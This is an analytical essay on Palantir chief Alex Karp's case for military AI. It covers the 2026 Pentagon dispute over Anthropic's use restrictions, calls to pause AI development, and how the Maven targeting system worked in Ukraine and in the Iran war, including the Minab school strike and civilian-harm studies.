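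In the contract talks that followed, the Pentagon wanted to permit "any lawful use" of Claude and delete the two restrictions. Military planners feared that a supplier's rule might stop their software mid-operation, and officials told Semafor that suppliers should have no say in how the military uses technology in operations. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and gave them six months to do so. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which required vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Hours later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CBS News that his company had been the "most lean forward" of all the AI companies. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that the country had to defend itself against "autocratic adversaries like China and like Russia". Anthropic then sued over the designation,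 and CSIS describes the results so far as mixed.

Karp sided with the Pentagon. Early in March he told a conference held by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that if Silicon Valley took everyone's white-collar jobs and also let down the military, the result would be "nationalization of our technology". He said voters on the left and the right would come to agree on this one thing, and he used a slur for anyone who thought otherwise. Gioino (2026) noted in *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud* that Palantir's military products relied on Claude, so the ban could force the company to rebuild them around other models in the middle of its contracts.

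Karp explained his position in several interviews on 12 March. He told TBPN, a technology talk show, that in war the Pentagon "has to be the arbiter of what gets deployed", but that constitutional rights should limit what the government does with AI at home. Mathews (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was 'never a sense'*, reported that Karp wanted technology companies to form a consortium and set their own limits on domestic use. Karp also said the Pentagon had no plans to use these products domestically. If that is right, a ban on domestic surveillance would not have restricted anything the military planned to do, and the argument was over who decides. His answer did not address the restriction on autonomous weapons, which does apply to use against foreign enemies.

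The government has not nationalised an AI company, but it has taken more control by other means. In June the White House made Anthropic disable a new model on security grounds, according to PBS News Hour's *Anthropic disables AI model after U.S. security directive* (2026). Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes another intervention, which concerned Anthropic's Mythos model and had no specific legal authority. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". These interventions concerned the dangers of the models themselves, so they only weakly support Karp's prediction, which was about lost jobs and disloyalty to the military.

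Karp was still angry in July, when he mocked AI companies on CNBC for a sales pitch that amounted to "I can't give it to the Department of War" (the administration's name for the Pentagon), as quoted by SiliconANGLE. By October, Palantir's Shyam Sankar had told CBS that Claude had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). The Pentagon now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which anyone can download and run.

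Sankar has an interest in saying so because Palantir advertises the ability to switch models. Michael had described the change as hard because connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work. He added that the Pentagon would never again depend on a single model. If Sankar is right, Anthropic's refusal caused the Pentagon several months of trouble and led to Anthropic losing its place in Maven. Karp is right that the country needs the technology sector, but it does not need every company in it. A company that refuses has less power than Karp or the protesters of 2018 thought.

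### Calls to slow down in 2026

Karp's view of a pause has hardly changed since 2023. In a remark that circulated online this year, he said that without adversaries he would be "very in favor of pausing this technology completely". The remark's date is uncertain, as gentic.news' *Palantir CEO's Stark Warning* (2026), an AI-generated article published on 13 March, took it from a post on X that the article dated to May 2025. In the interview with Mathews, which is better evidence of what he thought in March, Karp said he would favour "very heavy" legal constraints if he knew China, Russia and Iran would not build these tools, but he called it a fact, not an opinion, that they would.

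At the start of September he warned that being left behind in AI may be more dangerous for a country than the technology's harmful effects, according to IANS's *Being left behind in AI poses biggest risk to countries* (2026). On 12 September Amodei called for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk backed him. Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023, but Amodei and Altman run two of the companies that a slowdown would restrain. Karp had dismissed many of the letter's supporters because they had "no product", a criticism that did not apply to these men.

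Trump rejected the idea on 14 September and called fears of rogue AI a "hoax". Three days later, a CNBC presenter asked Karp where he stood on the wave of safety warnings. Tech Times UK's *Palantir CEO Asks 'How Can They Tell Me Not to Wear a Condom?'* (2026) reports that he mentioned Palantir's military work, then said that different organisations have different safety issues and that his clients were "livid" about one, the theft of their business methods and data by AI models. He said they believed AI companies "have to be nationalized". He did not answer the question about slowing down. In March he had presented nationalisation as a danger to the whole industry, but he was now passing on a demand to nationalise the companies that make the models.

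Another objection to the proposal, which does not depend on foreign adversaries, is that enforcing it would require extensive surveillance. In November Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training the most advanced models. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". Governments would have to check what happens inside data centres in their own countries and in rival ones.

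A slowdown of this kind would not pause military AI, because the Pentagon could keep using Maven with the models it already has. But Maven now relies on commercial language models for some of its functions, so slower progress at the AI companies would eventually slow the military's progress too. Karp's objection is therefore more relevant to frontier AI than it was in 2023.

### Whether adversaries will pause

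China and Russia are building military AI. China said in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that runs on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and can drive itself on support missions. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that uses AI to search for and choose its own targets. This is some of the evidence that Karp left out in 2023 and Meyer asked for. It does not show how well the systems work, since arms makers exaggerate and Ukraine has its own reasons to publicise Russian weapons.

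Karp told TBPN that only the United States and China now mattered, and that "us or them" would decide the world order. The two governments have since begun discussing limits. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). According to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026).

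Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks contained this. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower but clearer understanding that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

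None of these statements commits either country to stop building anything. A government can keep a person in every decision and still develop better targeting software as fast as it can. The talks are therefore compatible with the first half of the race claim, that adversaries will not pause, but they weaken the assumption in Karp's Senate statement that adversaries "do not share our reservations". The second half, that adversaries will punish American hesitation, remains untested because the United States did not hesitate. It increased its spending, rejected a slowdown and replaced the one supplier that refused its terms. It is also unknown how China would respond to an offer of a mutual, verified pause. Karp treats a refusal as certain, but a country's decision to build weapons while its rival does the same is weak evidence of what it would do if both could stop.

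## AI targeting in the wars in Ukraine and Iran

Two wars have tested Karp's comparison of algorithmic warfare with tactical nuclear weapons. Ukraine has used Palantir's software against Russia since 2022, and the United States used the Maven Smart System in its 2026 air campaign against Iran.

### How the Maven Smart System works

To its users, the Maven Smart System is a map on a screen. CSIS worked out what happens behind the map from public demonstrations, press reports and unpublished Palantir documents. A typical strike goes through these steps:

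1. The system gathers data from many sensors. The version at U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024, including drone video, radar and intercepted signals.
2. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target.
3. An analyst checks the label and accepts or rejects it.
4. The map shows the target alongside friendly forces and the civilian population.
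5. An algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit the target. The user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike.
6. The user chooses one and orders the strike.
7. Drones or satellites film the result, and the user assesses the damage.

Much of the time saved comes from the first step, gathering the data. Drew Cukor, by then retired from the Marines, said in March 2026 that people used to spend about 97% of their time on this and 3% on analysis. Staff also had to move each target by hand through eight or nine separate programs.

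Palantir later added large language models, which analysts use to question the system in ordinary English, search documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections and work out possible courses of action. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

Maven is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon, because people check the targets and order the strikes. But this distinction means little if they approve every target it shows them. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, but gives no error rates to support this.

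### Ukraine

Karp said in early 2023 that Palantir was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine. The company had an interest in saying so, but Ukrainian officers did use its software to find Russian tanks and guns. According to the title of Ignatius's December 2022 column, the algorithm had tipped the balance. Many of Ukraine's supporters hoped that winter that better information would keep Russia from winning.

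Three years later, neither side had won. At the end of 2025 Russia held about a fifth of Ukraine, slightly more than when Karp made his remark, and was still advancing slowly with heavy losses. Western weapons and Ukraine's own soldiers helped the country hold out, and the software may well have helped too, but it did not give Ukraine anything like the advantage of a nuclear monopoly. Russia does have tactical nuclear weapons, and fear of them limited the help Western governments gave.

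Cheap drones changed the front more than any other weapon. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60–70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. Ukrainian officials have given similar or higher figures for casualties, although nobody can count these reliably during the fighting.

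Pilots steered most of these drones by video, and Watling and Reynolds found that 60–80% of them failed to reach their targets. Jamming was a major reason, and AI helped drones overcome it. Most commonly, the pilot picks a target and software guides the drone over the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the video link. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that such guidance could raise the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, but that fully autonomous drones were not yet in regular use. Both armies redesign their drones every few months, so the share with some autonomy has probably grown since.

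Palantir contributed little to this technology, and Russia has it too. Maçães had expected the battlefield to become contested again once both sides had the new tools, and that is roughly what happened. In June 2026, Karp still cited Ukraine as proof of Maven's battlefield advantage, according to a summary of *CNBC's interview with Palantir CEO Alex Karp June 10th 2026* (2026).

### The targeting figures from Iran

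The war with Iran is a better test, because Iran had no nuclear weapons and no system known to match Maven. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The average over the 38 days was about 340 a day.

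The interval of 86 seconds does not show how long anyone spent on a target, because planners can prepare a list weeks before a war and many people can work on it at once. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026), John Arquilla, a veteran defence analyst, divided a day by 500 strikes and got just under three minutes for each decision. That figure would be right only if staff took the targets one at a time.

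In March, Palantir's Shyam Sankar said that preparing a thousand targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq had taken 50 to 100 analysts six months, while one person did the equivalent in two weeks in 2026, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw. Six months is about twelve times as long as two weeks, so with 50 to 100 analysts the older method took about 600 to 1,200 times as much labour.

By October he had changed the figures. Stan quotes him as saying that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. With eight-hour working days, that is about a 1,000-fold reduction in work, close to the earlier result. But the two statements can't describe the same task, because the old method takes at least twelve times as much work in the first statement as in the second.

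Neither version measures accuracy, but the figures can be used to estimate how much attention each target could get. Fifty analysts working for six months could spend about 50 hours on each of a thousand targets. One person could spend about five minutes on each in two weeks, or about 14 seconds on each in four hours. Lawyers and commanders may still review the list afterwards, and much of the old work was drudgery, but a planner with 14 seconds for each target is relying on the data being right.

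The best evidence from outside Palantir comes from U.S. Army exercises in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 team with more than 2,000 staff. The reduction in staff is impressive, but the team achieved it in exercises, where it faced no enemy fire and targeting mistakes killed no one.

Estimates of how much Maven increased the number of strikes also differ. CSIS says 1,000 targets in a day is ten times what was possible before, whereas Sankar claimed only "more than twice as much per day" in Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*.

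After the first days, Maven's capacity to process targets probably did not limit the campaign. Rudaw cites a Washington Post report that Maven could process 5,000 targets a day once it had language models. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) reported that actual strikes settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. By July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was "mostly exhausted", so more speed would not have helped him much.

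### The outcome by November 2026

The campaign killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on its first day. Pakistan mediated a two-week ceasefire on 8 April. By then, Iranian authorities and a US-based human rights group put Iranian deaths at roughly 3,500. Cooper said the United States had achieved its military objectives in under 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region.

In June, Trump declared a peace deal complete, but Iran kept attacking and charged ships a toll to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil. Trump said in July that the ceasefire was over, even as talks continued, according to The Straits Times' *US seeks free Strait of Hormuz access from Iran* (2026). By August, two rounds of diplomacy had produced pauses but no lasting agreement, according to Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026).

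In late November, Khamenei's son was leading Iran, which was still striking American forces and the few tankers that risked entering the strait. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Trump and Vice President JD Vance had acknowledged that the war probably contributed to the Republicans' midterm defeats.

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". In his view, the targeting systems produce as many valuable targets as possible but do not assess whether striking them achieves anything. Arquilla concluded that strategic air power had failed yet again, even with AI, and blamed the U.S. Air Force's obsession with tempo.

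Shuker and Milburn (2026), in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, explain how Iran withstood the bombing. Since 2005 it had prepared a decentralised command that could keep working after an enemy killed its leaders. It then attacked the Gulf states and closed the strait, which put pressure on Washington through the world economy. They argue that Iran had a theory of victory, while Washington "pursued a list of targets". Greater speed from Maven would not have corrected the administration's misjudgment of Iran. Officials familiar with the planning said that the administration had underestimated Iran's willingness to close the strait and could probably have prevented the closure by stationing ships there first.

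The war is better described as unresolved than as an Iranian victory. There is no peace, and Iran has lost its leader, thousands of people and much of its military strength. Shuker and Milburn's claim in July that Iran was "dictating the terms of the peace" now looks too strong.

Sankar based Palantir's case on productivity, calling the campaign the first large combat operation that AI had made "substantially more productive", in remarks quoted in Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). Faster threat warnings give this claim some support beyond the number of strikes, since they can save aircrews regardless of the war's outcome. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, said that AI had cut the time for a warning to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

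It is hard to say how much AI contributed to either the success or the failure. The United States would have had overwhelming air superiority over Iran without Maven, and it had failed to bomb determined opponents into submission long before Maven existed. Its political aims also shifted during the war. When Pigman asked about Maven's performance, the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment. The strategic failure and the number of strikes are therefore both weak evidence of how well the software works.

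The Iran war is stronger evidence against Karp because he claimed so much. At a Palantir event in March 2026, he described "a have, have-not world" and said that cutting the kill chain from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. Eight months later, Iran was still closing the strait. Karp could reply that nuclear weapons do not guarantee victory either. The United States had them in Korea and Vietnam, fought opponents that did not, and won neither war. But this defence leaves very little of his claim about the battlefield. If he means only that the software lets an army destroy more, the destruction still comes from bombs and missiles, and nothing in the Iranian figures suggests an increase on a nuclear scale.

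Sankar also told Fox News that the campaign had "proven the deterrent capability". It did not deter Iran from attacking the Gulf states or shipping. It may have impressed other governments, especially China's, but the campaign provides no evidence of that.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Estimates of the death toll range from about 150 to at least 175. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives two detailed counts. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, and independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media have given a figure of 168, which some reports describe as the number of children killed and others as the total. That probably explains part of the confusion.

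The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Lotz (2026) reports in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* that Cooper told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, and that Trump said in June that "mistakes are made". In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The mission called the school "clearly identifiable" (The New Indian Express, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026) and judged that American forces had acted recklessly (Ynetnews, *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*, 2026). It wrote to Washington and got no answer. Critics of the mission's legal reasoning include Rona (2026), who wrote in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that it could have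 made a more convincing case.

Outdated intelligence is the most widely reported cause of the strike on the school. The school stands next to a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Arquilla writes that the targeting data predated the school's opening a decade ago. People decided to strike, but nobody checked the old data against recent satellite images. O'Connor adds that media reports, citing American officials, also mention ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

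The Pentagon had still not released its inquiry in late November, so AI's part remains unclear. A model may have proposed the building as a target, or Maven may only have displayed a database entry that a person had made years before. Sankar denies that AI picks targets. Even if he is right, Maven could have contributed by moving a bad record through the process faster than anyone could question it. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer recognised the problem from the war in Ukraine and called it a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

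People also make such errors without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which copies existing practice can speed up such errors. He said armed forces rarely ask for features that would prevent harm to civilians. Such a feature might have compared the Minab record with a current image and flagged the school.

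### The Airwars study of Somalia

One strike cannot show whether AI makes civilian deaths more or less common. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, looked for a pattern in earlier American operations in Somalia (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*). The United States had been carrying out raids and drone strikes there for over a decade when Maven's models arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017, so Shabibi could compare the years before and after. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased with the introduction of AI, and no evidence that AI had reduced it.

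The finding is evidence against the promise that better software will make war more precise, but it does not show that Maven caused the increase. The Pentagon does not disclose which strikes used the algorithms. In March 2017, nine months before the algorithms arrived, Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and the number of strikes then rose. More strikes can cause more deaths regardless of the software. If the special operators in Lawfare's account disconnected the software quickly, it could not have had much effect either way.

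Shabibi also describes one case in which Maven's role is clearer, the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. The software detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Helicopter fire killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The software had correctly detected a vehicle but could not identify the people inside. The U.S. military rejected Barakat's account, and the Pentagon never published the results of a second review.
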